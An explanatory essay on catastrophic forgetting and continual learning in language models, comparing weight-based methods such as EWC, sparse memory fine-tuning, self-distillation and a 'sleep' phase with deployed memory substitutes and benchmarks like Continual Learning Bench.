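In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which replaces the stored examples with a record of which weights mattered. While the model learns task B, training minimizes

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here L_B is the loss on task B, wᵢ* is the value that weight i had at the end of task A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, known as the Fisher information, estimates how important weight i is to task A. It is the squared rate at which the log-probability of the model's answers changes with the weight, averaged over examples. If Fᵢ is zero, the penalty does not restrict the weight.

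In the two-weight model, Fᵢ is just the square of the i-th input, if we assume that answers contain random noise with a variance of 1. Training on A ends at (1, 0), and A's input is (1, 0), so F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. While learning B, the model minimizes

½(w₁ + w₂)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)²

The two terms are both zero only at (1, −1), so training ends there for any positive λ. At first, both weights fall, as they do without the penalty. Then the penalty pulls the first weight back to 1 while the second keeps falling to −1. The model learns B without forgetting A, and training no longer needs A's example.

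This works because A depends on only one weight. Suppose we swap the inputs, so that A has the input (1, 1) and the right answer 1, and B has the input (1, 0) and the right answer 0. Training on A from (0, 0) now ends at (0.5, 0.5), and both weights have an importance of 1. While learning B, the model minimizes

½w₁² + (λ/2)[(w₁ − 0.5)² + (w₂ − 0.5)²]

The minimum is at w₁ = 0.5λ/(1 + λ) and w₂ = 0.5, so the result depends on λ:

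| Penalty strength λ | Final weights | Answer on A (target 1) | Answer on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.05, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | (0.45, 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The errors on A and B always add up to 0.5, so a stronger penalty only moves error from A to B. The weights (0, 1) would solve both tasks, but training can't reach them. Task A needs the two weights to add up to 1, so the first can fall without raising the error on A if the second rises by the same amount. EWC can't represent this because it penalizes each weight separately. B's loss doesn't move the second weight, and the penalty holds it at 0.5.

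A penalty on the sum of the weights, (λ/2)(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², would lead to (0, 1). In general, such a penalty needs a number for every pair of weights, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ numbers for the small Qwen model with 494 million weights. EWC needs only two extra numbers per weight, its old value and its importance.

EWC has other weaknesses in large networks. The importance values describe the old loss accurately only near the old weights, and each new task makes more weights hard to change, leaving less room for learning. Developers also need examples of the old abilities to compute the importance values, so someone who downloads a model faces the same problem as with replay. In one of Kirkpatrick's experiments, a network that learned ten Atari games in turn with EWC kept far more of what it had learned than a network with ordinary training, but did not match ten separate networks. In Feng and colleagues'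 comparison, EWC closed only a third of the gap to joint training.

Other methods penalize changes in the model's outputs. Wolfe describes distillation, in which a developer adds a second loss that rises when the new model's outputs move away from the old model's. The weights can change together as long as the outputs stay similar. Distillation protects old abilities only on the inputs used to compare the two models, so it often needs old examples or good substitutes.

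### Added weights

A developer can also freeze the old weights and put new knowledge in new ones. The most popular version is LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each large matrix in the model and trains only the thin ones. A 2,048-by-2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million weights. At rank 8, meaning the thin matrices are 8 numbers wide, LoRA adds 32,768 weights to it, or 0.8% of the original number.

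LoRA alone does not prevent forgetting. Every method in Feng and colleagues' table, including ordinary fine-tuning, trains only LoRA weights, and ordinary fine-tuning's score still fell to 8.2 on the text generation tasks. The original weights stay intact, but the model uses them together with the added weights, and training on each new task overwrites what the previous task stored in the added weights.

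Giving every task its own module solves this problem, because later training can't change the earlier modules. But the system then has to choose the right module for each question, and users don't usually say which task their question belongs to. Storage also grows with each task. A thousand modules of the size above would hold almost eight times as many weights as the original matrix. Chen and colleagues point out that isolation also prevents one task from benefiting much from what the model learned on another. For example, training a new module on pharmacology would not improve an earlier one trained on cardiology.

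Some methods try to combine the modules. O-LoRA trains each new module in directions at right angles to the earlier ones, so changes for one task interfere less with the others. It did better than EWC on the classification tasks but much worse on text generation, where it scored 23.7 against EWC's 32.9. A method that routes inputs among several LoRA modules scored 35.3 on the sequence of 15 mixed tasks, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Keeping tasks apart seems easier when each has a few fixed labels than when the model must write free text.

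Chen and colleagues also describe SupSup, which adds no weights. It keeps one fixed network and finds a mask for each task that selects which weights to use. Each mask takes one bit per weight, or about 62 megabytes for the small Qwen model. Like separate modules, SupSup prevents forgetting completely if the system can identify the current task.

### Updating only a few weights

Sparse memory fine-tuning keeps a single set of weights but changes very few of them at a time. It uses a memory layer, a table with a million slots that each hold 1,024 trainable numbers. For every token, the layer looks up a small number of matching slots and combines their contents. Lin and colleagues put this layer in the middle of a model with 1.3 billion weights.

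Changing all the slots that a new fact activates would still cause forgetting, because some of them also help with grammar or common topics. Lin and colleagues therefore rank slots by a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score = (share of lookups in this batch) × ln((N + 1)/(n + 1))

N is the number of batches in a reference set of general text, 1,000 here, and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that accounts for 5% of the lookups for a new fact scores zero if every reference batch also used it, because ln(1) = 0. A slot with 1% of the lookups scores 0.045 if only 10 reference batches used it. Training then changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots, which hold about 0.05% of the numbers in the table.

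Lin and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 trivia facts one after another, with several paraphrases of each fact in a batch, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of general knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after fine-tuning all the weights, by 71% after LoRA and by 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, which taught the model the new facts at least as well. The sparse method used a simpler optimizer than the other two. When all three used the same optimizer, the sparse method still caused less forgetting, but its advantage was smaller.

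Training with sparse updates requires the counts from the reference text, but no stored examples or information about when one task ends and another begins. The method's main limitation was that the model had to have a memory layer from the start. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added one to an existing small Qwen model and report that the model learned new facts with minimal forgetting.

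All of this evidence concerns facts, which a system could also look up in a document. Lin and colleagues want models that improve at coding or reasoning from experience, but they have not shown that sparse updates can do this. Storing a fact about one swimmer may take only a few slots that nothing else uses, but learning a better way to debug programs probably requires changing much more of the model.

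### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from another source, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even without replay or any other protection.

Researchers compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. In reinforcement learning, the language model's reward depended only on whether its answer was right. A training run that changes a model less both learns less and forgets less, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task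 equally well. The language model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as it improved through reinforcement learning, but they fell sharply when supervised fine-tuning produced even small gains in mathematics.

To explain the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues used a much smaller task. A network receives a picture of a handwritten digit and must answer with any even digit if the pictured digit is even, or any odd digit if it is odd, so many different ways of answering are perfect. For a picture of a 4, the network might initially give 60% to "4", 20% to "8" and 20% to odd digits. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers and pushes the network toward 75% for "4" and 25% for "8", keeping their original ratio. A supervised data set might label the picture "8", which pushes the network toward 100% for "8".

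KL divergence measures how far apart two such distributions are. One version averages ln(new probability/old probability) over the new model's answers. This average is ln 1.25, or 0.22, for reinforcement learning and ln 5, or 1.61, for the supervised labels. Shenfeld and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward reaches, of all the perfect solutions, the one with the smallest such divergence from the starting model.

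This divergence predicted forgetting. In the digit experiment, a curve based on the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting when the divergence was averaged over the old model's answers, and 93% when it was averaged over the new model's. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained between 34% and 58%, even when they emphasized the same weights as EWC does. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

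Shenfeld and colleagues also used the digit task to test the explanation directly. They worked out the set of correct labels closest to the network's original answers and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so the benefit comes from staying close to the old answers, which reinforcement learning does automatically.

Researchers disagreed about which part of reinforcement learning reduces forgetting. Song Lai and colleagues, who also found this effect, credited learning from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training a model only on its own correct answers, and it forgot as little as with full reinforcement learning. A method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. This supports the view that whose answers the model trains on matters more than whether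 they include wrong ones.

Wolfe describes Lai's experiment, in which a Qwen model learned seven image tasks one after another. With supervised fine-tuning, the model averaged 54% across all seven tasks at the end. With reinforcement learning, it did almost as well as a model trained on all the tasks at once, even without replaying old data.

Reinforcement learning can't replace supervised fine-tuning everywhere, because it needs an automatic way to judge answers and a model that occasionally succeeds. A model trained before an earthquake has almost no chance of listing the affected regions correctly, so there is rarely a correct answer to reward. Shenfeld and colleagues can't explain why a large change in answers on the new task damages unrelated abilities.

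### Self-distillation

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, keep the main advantage of reinforcement learning but use worked examples in place of a reward. Their method relies on a model's ability to use information in its context:

1. The model receives a question and writes an answer. In this role, it is the student.
2. A second copy, the teacher, receives the same question together with an expert's answer as an example.
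3. For each token the student wrote, the program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to possible next tokens.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

The student practices on its own answers and learns to respond as if it had seen the example. The method works only if the example improves the teacher's answers without changing their style much. In a test of tool use, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of the problems without examples and all of them with examples. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with supervised fine-tuning.

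The same model then learned to answer chemistry questions, use tools and answer medical questions, in that order. With self-distillation, it learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with supervised fine-tuning, its performance on each skill fell as soon as training moved to the next. Self-distillation also worked for new facts. After self-distillation on material about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%.

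Training with self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning and 2.5 times as much computation. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation scored lower than supervised fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points higher with 7 billion and 7 points higher with 14 billion, probably because larger models make better use of the examples. The student sometimes copied openings such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, even when it had no text. Developers could mostly prevent this by ignoring the first few tokens during training.

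Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some forgetting remains. They also had trouble turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length, a larger change in behavior than the method handles well. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds little difference between self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning when a model learns only one task, and describes a trade-off between accuracy on that task and keeping earlier knowledge. The experiments' single-task gains may therefore depend on the models and data, but better retention has more theoretical support.

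Repeating the method could cause new problems. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a teacher with very informative examples taught models to stop expressing doubt while reasoning. The models quickly improved on the training problems, but their performance on different kinds of problems fell by up to 40%. Other researchers saw training collapse after repeated rounds.

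### From Nested Learning to a sleep phase

Behrouz and colleagues at Google have worked on redesigning the model so that it can keep learning. Their 2025 paper Nested Learning starts from the observation that the parts of a language model learn at two extreme speeds. Attention, which finds relevant earlier tokens in the context, adapts immediately but keeps nothing afterward, while the feedforward layers, which hold much of the model's knowledge, stay frozen.

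Their experimental design, Hope, adds layers that update at intermediate speeds. For example, one layer might update every 1,000 steps, the next every 5,000 and the slowest every 10,000. Each update uses everything that arrived since the layer's previous update. If a fast layer overwrites something, a slower one may still hold it, and the fast layer can relearn it from the slower one.

This postpones forgetting but does not rule it out. At step 10,000, all three layers in the example update at once, so the model can lose knowledge from all of them together. The number of weights also stays the same, and eventually new knowledge has to replace old. *Language Models Need Sleep*, from June 2026, tries to solve both problems by adding a phase in which the model takes in no new data. Before a fast layer updates, the program goes through three steps:

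1. It calculates the layer's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It unlocks a small set of unused weights in the next slower layer. The current model acts as the teacher, and the student is a copy with the fast layer's new weights. Training adjusts only the newly unlocked weights, until the student answers like the teacher. All the training text comes from the model itself.
3. It applies the fast layer's update, activates the newly trained weights, and clears the extra weights that earlier sleep phases had added to the fast layer, so that they can store something new.

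The old weights in the slower layer don't change during the transfer, so the transfer can't overwrite them. In effect, this combines distillation with added weights. Training also rewards the student for continuing the teacher's texts in a similar way, because distillation alone gave the student the knowledge without teaching it to use that knowledge.

A second stage, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, is meant to improve the model further. The model writes many practice texts about what it recently learned, and the program keeps the most promising ones. The program then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each of these and rewards the model for texts that made a copy better at the task.

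The best evidence on forgetting comes from two kinds of test. In one, a model learned to sort text into a growing number of categories, up to 150 types of customer request. It was more accurate with the sleep phase than with EWC and several other methods on all three data sets. In the other, models had to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that were not in their training data. An ordinary model did much worse when it learned the languages one after the other than when it learned each separately. A model with three sleep stages almost matched its results from learning them separately.

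Other tests measured learning, not retention. Models read passages and later answered questions about them without the text:

| Method | After 1 passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method that generates its own training text | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, with layers at four speeds | 48.9% | 46.2% |
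| The same without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the improvement came from dreaming, which builds on SEAL. On competition mathematics, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights scored 79.2% with the sleep method and 76.4% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlocking new weights contributed only about one point there. On eight visual puzzles with five attempts each, the sleep method succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%, a difference of only three successes in 40 attempts.

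The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion weights. The sorting test included no replay method, although simple replay easily beat EWC in Feng and colleagues' comparison. A sleep step takes about four times the computation of an ordinary fine-tuning step, but fine-tuning needed 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same mathematics scores. Google Research's October 2026 post *The sleep framework* presents the method as a way for models to integrate new facts continuously, but the published tests cover at most a few hundred passages or categories, so they support a more modest claim.

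### Sutton and Javed's claim of a cure

Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, is more optimistic. According to the summary of Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind his and Khurram Javed's continual backpropagation algorithm. In July 2026, Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen to start a laboratory for AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He founded the lab, called Oak Lab, with Javed, his former student.

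Dohare and colleagues used continual backpropagation, which resets little-used units, to prevent loss of plasticity. It trains the network as usual and keeps a usefulness score for each unit. The score is a running average of the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. Every so often, the algorithm resets the unit with the lowest score, giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero. The unit then has no effect on the network's output until training changes its outgoing weights. New units are exempt from resetting for a while because they would otherwise always have the lowest scores. With 1,000 units in a layer and a reset rate of one in 100,000 per step, the algorithm resets one unit every 100 steps.

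Dohare and colleagues tested their networks only on the current task, so the algorithm's success doesn't show that the networks remembered earlier ones. Nothing in the algorithm stops ordinary training from overwriting a useful unit. The two-weight model has no idle units to reset, so the algorithm would not stop it from forgetting task A. Resetting could make forgetting worse, because a unit that matters only in rare situations may look useless most of the time.

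Sutton was referring to the ideas behind the algorithm, which could support a stronger method. A method that measures how useful each unit is can also protect the useful ones. Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood, also at the University of Alberta, proposed such a method in 2024. It makes small changes to useful weights and larger, partly random changes to the others. In tests where the data changed hundreds of times without any signal, it kept improving while many other methods got worse. The networks were small, however, and scoring weights individually has the same limitation as EWC, because it can't identify weights that could safely change together.

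Sutton and Javed also have a different goal from most researchers who want to preserve a language model's abilities. They argue that the world is far more complex than any system that learns about it, so what a system knows is always approximate and it has to keep updating. Some forgetting is harmless for such a system if it can quickly relearn what it needs. But a hospital would probably not accept a model that forgot how to read drug allergies, even if it could relearn quickly. The claim that forgetting is "totally curable" remains a research hypothesis until a network keeps a wide range of old abilities through long training.

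### What the experiments leave untested

The main experiments differ in what they demand of the learner:

| Method | Largest model (weights) | Longest sequence | Needs to know when tasks change | Uses old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOREVER | 13 billion | 15 tasks | Yes | 2% of each earlier task |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts or 1,824 passages | No | Counts from general text |
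| Self-distillation | 14 billion on one task, 7 billion in sequence | 3 skills | No, but the skills came in separate blocks | No |
| Sleep | 8 billion | Up to 150 categories | No, it follows a fixed schedule | Text the model generates |

Companies would want a model to learn for months or years, through many thousands of updates. Small losses are hard to see in short tests. If each update removed 0.5% of an old ability, the model would still have 98.5% of it after three updates and 93% after 15, but 37% after 200. Real losses may level off, but a test of three skills is too short to show whether they do. Short tests can also miss loss of plasticity, which built up over many tasks in Dohare and colleagues' experiments.

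Real experience also isn't divided into labeled tasks. A coding assistant might receive a new programming library, a user's complaint and a question about cooking within a few minutes, and some of its input will be wrong. FOREVER resets its clock and saves a copy of the weights at the start of each task, so someone has to mark where each task starts. Sparse memory fine-tuning doesn't need these markers, but the researchers tested it only on true statements they had chosen for the model to learn. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy examples and ordinary conversations to future work.

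Replay can't protect an ability if nobody thought to store examples of it. Methods that keep no old data have a related problem, because their developers still need to find out what the model has forgotten. The self-distillation experiments used six general benchmarks for this, but a model with millions of users has far more abilities than six benchmarks can check.

The largest model in the table has 14 billion weights, while Kimi K2, an open Chinese model from 2025, has about a trillion. Larger models may forget less, but the heavy pretraining that Marek and colleagues studied may offset some of that benefit. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know whether the link between KL divergence and forgetting holds for the largest models.

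## What deployed systems do instead, and how near a solution is

In late 2026, most AI products that learn from their users store what they learn as text outside the model and later put some of it back into the context. Because the model's weights don't change, new lessons can't overwrite old abilities, but the system can still lose lessons or apply them wrongly.

### What happens to one correction

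Suppose a hospital pharmacist uses an AI agent to collect drug allergies from referral letters. The agent misses one, and the pharmacist explains that the Northside clinic lists allergies on the last page, under "reactions".

The simplest option is to leave the correction in the conversation. The agent then has the pharmacist's exact words and the letter it misread, and can apply the correction to the next letter. However, the model has to process the whole conversation every time it answers. If each letter adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation is 200,000 tokens long after 100 letters, but the model's inputs add up to 2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100), or about 10 million tokens. Companies reduce this computation by saving intermediate results for text that hasn't changed. The correction is also lost when the pharmacist opens a new conversation.

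Long conversations eventually fill the context, so many agents compact them, replacing older text with a summary. The summary may keep an instruction such as "check the last page" but drop the reason for it. Dwarkesh Patel described this problem in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he interviews AI researchers. He wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid improvements they had worked hard on together because the summary left out the reasons for them.

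With retrieval, the agent saves the correction in a database and searches it when a new letter arrives. The database can be much larger than any context, and it outlasts the conversation. But AI Engineer, a site for software developers, explains that saving information doesn't make it visible to the model. The application has to find the note and include it in the input. If the next letter from Northside carries only a doctor's name, a search for similar text may miss the note. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) found that old and new experiences compete for the limited space in the context, so the trade-off between stability and plasticity moves from the weights to retrieval. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent that saves freely learns quickly but fills its store with duplicates and contradictions. If Northside redesigns its letters, the search may return both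 the old instruction and the new one.

Many agents also write notes for themselves, or skill files, which are reusable instructions for a kind of task. Our agent might write, "In referral letters, check the last page for allergies." This note is short and may help with other clinics, but it no longer mentions Northside, so the agent may look in the wrong place when a letter comes from elsewhere. Each time the agent rewrites its notes, it could introduce another error like this. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tests this with puzzles from known families, so that researchers can see when a model wrongly merges the lessons of two families despite receiving correct examples.

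Even imperfect memory usually works better than none. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models over 346 rounds of work, and the same agent software did better with each kind of memory than without any. However, adding a separate memory system to the software's own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

The company's remaining option is to include the conversation in its next model's training data. The model then doesn't have to search for the lesson or keep it in the context, and the lesson could help every user. But the pharmacist has to wait weeks or months, and one remark about one clinic will probably have no noticeable effect among billions of other tokens. The hospital may also forbid the company to train on its data. Retraining works better for lessons that many users teach, such as how to use a popular new programming library.

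### Outdated information in the context

A model can have the latest information in its context and still use an outdated version. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) describes experiments by Wang and Sun in which models read a stream of values, with later ones replacing earlier ones, and then had to give the latest. A patient's changing dose is a similar case. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of outdated values, even though the right answer came immediately before the question. The models usually answered with an outdated value, and telling them to ignore earlier values helped only a little.

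Part of the reason is how attention works. It gives each entry in the context a weight proportional to e raised to the entry's score. If the current value scores s points higher than each of n outdated values, its share of the attention is

e^s / (e^s + n)

If the current value's attention score is 3 points higher than each outdated value's, it gets 95% of the attention when there is one outdated value, 67% when there are 10, 17% when there are 100 and 2% when there are 1,000. To keep its share constant, its advantage must grow by 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in outdated values. Real models combine many such calculations, so this example explains why the problem grows but doesn't predict how badly a given model will do.

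Xie trained a small extra network to detect outdated entries and reduce their weight. At an interference depth of 10, the model found the current value 97% of the time, compared with less than 18% for five other methods. The model had only 793,000 parameters, so it's not yet clear whether this would help a leading model. An application can also delete outdated entries itself, but only if it can identify them.

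### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) designed *Continual Learning Bench* to measure whether a system does better because of its earlier experience. It has six sequences of problems, in software engineering, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, database questions, poker and sales forecasting. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page lists 301 problems in total.

In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a collection of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it leaves unused. An agent that remembers how the database works therefore earns more as it goes on. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

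Asawa and colleagues run each system with its accumulated experience and again with a fresh start on every problem. If the average rewards are r_exp and r_fresh, and the highest possible reward is r_max, then

gain = (r_exp − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

Suppose an agent saves 40% of its queries when it starts fresh and 55% with experience. Its gain is the improvement divided by the share it could still have saved, which is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. A model that learns nothing has a gain of zero, however strong it is. A second measure, normalized reward, compares overall performance by replacing the agent's own fresh-start result (r_fresh) with that of GPT-5.4.

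| Model and kind of memory | Normalized reward | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history in context | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| GPT-5.4, full history in context | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| GPT-5.4 with Mem0 (retrieves ten saved memories) | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full history in context | 10.2% | 19.5% | $49.60 |
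| GPT-5.4 with ACE (updates a playbook after each problem) | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results clearly support this for ACE, which cost more than three times as much as the full history with the same model and gained less than half as much. The support is weaker for Mem0, which had nearly the same gain and cost as the full history. The results also differ greatly between sequences. The best system learned quickly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, but experience hardly helped it in poker, software engineering or disease forecasting.

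Asawa and colleagues measure retention and adaptation separately after each change in the environment. Gain on the first problem after a change measures how well a system carries over old knowledge, and gain on the following problems measures how well it adapts. Sonnet with a notepad retained the most but adapted less well. Claude Code and Sonnet with its full history adapted quickly, while ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history carried over almost nothing. Some agents also failed to correct early mistakes about the database, even though the feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

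The models in the table came out between February and April 2026, and each sequence has at most tens of problems, so the scores don't show what today's best systems could learn over months.

### Other tests and newer models

The order of the tasks affects what such a test can show. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares streams of coding, research and language reasoning tasks in which later tasks reuse parts of earlier solutions with ordinary streams that don't guarantee this. Only the streams designed for reuse clearly showed which memory designs learned better. On ordinary streams and on separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. Reported accuracy on the coding tasks was 66.7% on a first pass and 64.6% on a second, so repeating the material brought no visible benefit.

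*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests newer models on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that an agent must pass in order. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. Feedback on a failed attempt and a chance to revise it raised the median system's score by 5.3 points. Without a comparison with fresh starts, these totals can't separate learning from general ability. A system that learned nothing but had a constant 76% chance of passing each level it reached would do almost the same, passing about 47% of the levels and finishing 25% of the tasks.

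The best sign of recent progress comes from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which tests whether models improve with practice at an obscure wilderness board game. A model plays ten games, keeps notes, and receives the better score from its last two, out of a maximum of 21 objectives. Epoch AI compares this with a run of only two games, which leaves no time to practice. In July 2026, practice made no measurable difference or lowered scores. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice in one setting, and other leading models achieved two or three more.

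Practice still has limits. Epoch AI stopped running 18-game sessions because the extra games had little effect. An outside audit in July found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant stories. Keeping more context helped some models but not others. When models compacted their history at 250,000 tokens instead of much later, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

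### Whether the substitutes are enough

Patel thinks they are not. By June 2025 he had spent more than 100 hours building tools to edit transcripts and choose clips for his podcast, and he rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and learning what he and the audience liked, but the models had no comparable way to improve. He reasoned that a model could do many of an employee's tasks and still be unable to replace the employee, so he estimated that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped at that point.

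Patel compares writing instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. The comparison fits what happens between conversations better than what happens within one. Patel found that a model's suggestions improved after he rewrote several of its paragraphs, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Results from Continual Learning Bench support his doubts about notes, since Sonnet's reward was 22.3% with the full history and 3.5% with a notepad. But an agent that carefully wrote down the correction about Northside would lose nothing important. How far notes can replace learning therefore depends on how much of a job people can put into words.

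Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the Dwarkesh Podcast comments that reinforcement learning could work much as people learn on the job, by noticing what went well and adjusting. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples, but he considered these differences of degree. He also thought something other than learning limited models on most useful tasks. At the time, they could not match a person given three hours for a software task. Now that models can do much longer tasks, this objection is somewhat weaker, and inability to learn may account for more of what still limits them.

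Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told Patel that white-collar tasks were valuable enough, and data on them easy enough to collect, for companies to automate them within five years even without further progress in AI. Models would be trained in advance instead of learning on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that companies were paying for such training, teaching models to use web browsers and Excel, and argued that this would make little sense if models could soon learn like people. But a company that expected such models in three years could still profit from selling models with those skills until then.

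Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks that once AI systems are better than the best human programmers, they will speed up progress in algorithms and soon produce flexible learning. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* makes a similar argument, in which automated researchers find an algorithm that needs far fewer examples. Both arguments could hold even if today's substitutes for continual learning aren't enough for ordinary jobs, as long as they are enough for AI research, where much of the work is in text and code.

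Leading researchers were divided too. In September 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named continual learning among the abilities that AI systems still lacked. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said much the same a month later. In February 2026 Dario Amodei told Patel that it might not be a barrier, because broad training and long contexts could take AI most of the way without it. Richard Sutton's view is the furthest from Amodei's. According to Sequoia Capital, he thinks that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence and wants agents to learn continuously from their own experience.

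The growth in AI companies' revenue since then shows that AI can be very valuable without continual learning. But no published test has shown a system getting steadily better at one job over months, as Patel wants an editor to do.

### Effort on the original problem

Good substitutes could slow research on learning in the weights by making it less urgent. Greenblatt suggested in 2025 that companies had easier ways to improve their models, so few people were trying more complex kinds of continual learning in ordinary use. Academic researchers also have reason to study notes and retrieval because they can test them with the best commercial models, whose weights they can't change.

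Researchers have so far used recent continual learning benchmarks mainly to test methods that leave a model's weights unchanged. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists five other benchmarks that test whether language agents learn across tasks, including AgentCL and Continual Learning Bench. Asawa and colleagues tested only memory based on context, though they would like others to add methods that change the weights. Every system tested in *Continual Learning Exam* had frozen weights. A method that changes weights safely would have to do well on these same tests.

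Research on weights hasn't necessarily shrunk. Self-distillation and Google's sleep method both date from 2026, and Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab that year. The substitutes have probably taken a larger share of the attention while the total grew, but nobody has good figures because companies don't publish how many people or chips they assign to the problem.

### Three grades of solution

People who disagree about whether continual learning is nearly solved often have different achievements in mind. Three grades, each with its own resolution criterion, would make the disagreement easier to settle:

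1. Safe periodic updates. A developer updates one model's weights every month for a year and may replay old data. Each update has to teach the new material. Outsiders test 100 abilities that they have not disclosed, and after a year the model may not have lost more than 2% of its right answers on any of them, after correcting for lucky guesses.
2. Steady learning by one deployed system. A system does a real job for six months, including at least 1,000 tasks and one major change in the rules. Its gain over a fresh copy has to be higher in the sixth month than in the third and at least as high as a typical new employee's improvement. It also has to do its early tasks as well as before, unless the rules for them have changed. It may use notes, new weights or anything else.
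3. Lessons merged from many copies. A thousand copies do different jobs for a month, and the developer combines what they learned into one system. In a random sample of these jobs, the combined system has to keep at least 90% of each copy's gain, without revealing one employer's confidential information to another.

The numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but setting them in advance matters more than their exact values. The second grade allows any method because an employer cares whether the system learns, not where it stores what it learned.

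No published result meets any of the three criteria. Companies are closest to meeting the first. They already release improved models every few weeks and can mix in old training data, so one may be able to meet it now. The usual benchmark scores would not prove this, because they can hide lost abilities.

The second grade is further off. The best gain on Continual Learning Bench was 25.4%, over short sequences, and Epoch AI saw little benefit from practice beyond ten games. But within about three months, practice went from giving no benefit to adding five objectives, so these results may soon be out of date.

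There is hardly any public evidence for the third grade. Training on many users' conversations combines lessons, but companies have not shown that the resulting model keeps most of what each user taught it. In *AI 2027*, developers fine-tune a model weekly and later daily, using more and more data from real jobs, before they find a better method. Such frequent fine-tuning would be a plausible way to reach this grade if it did not damage other abilities.

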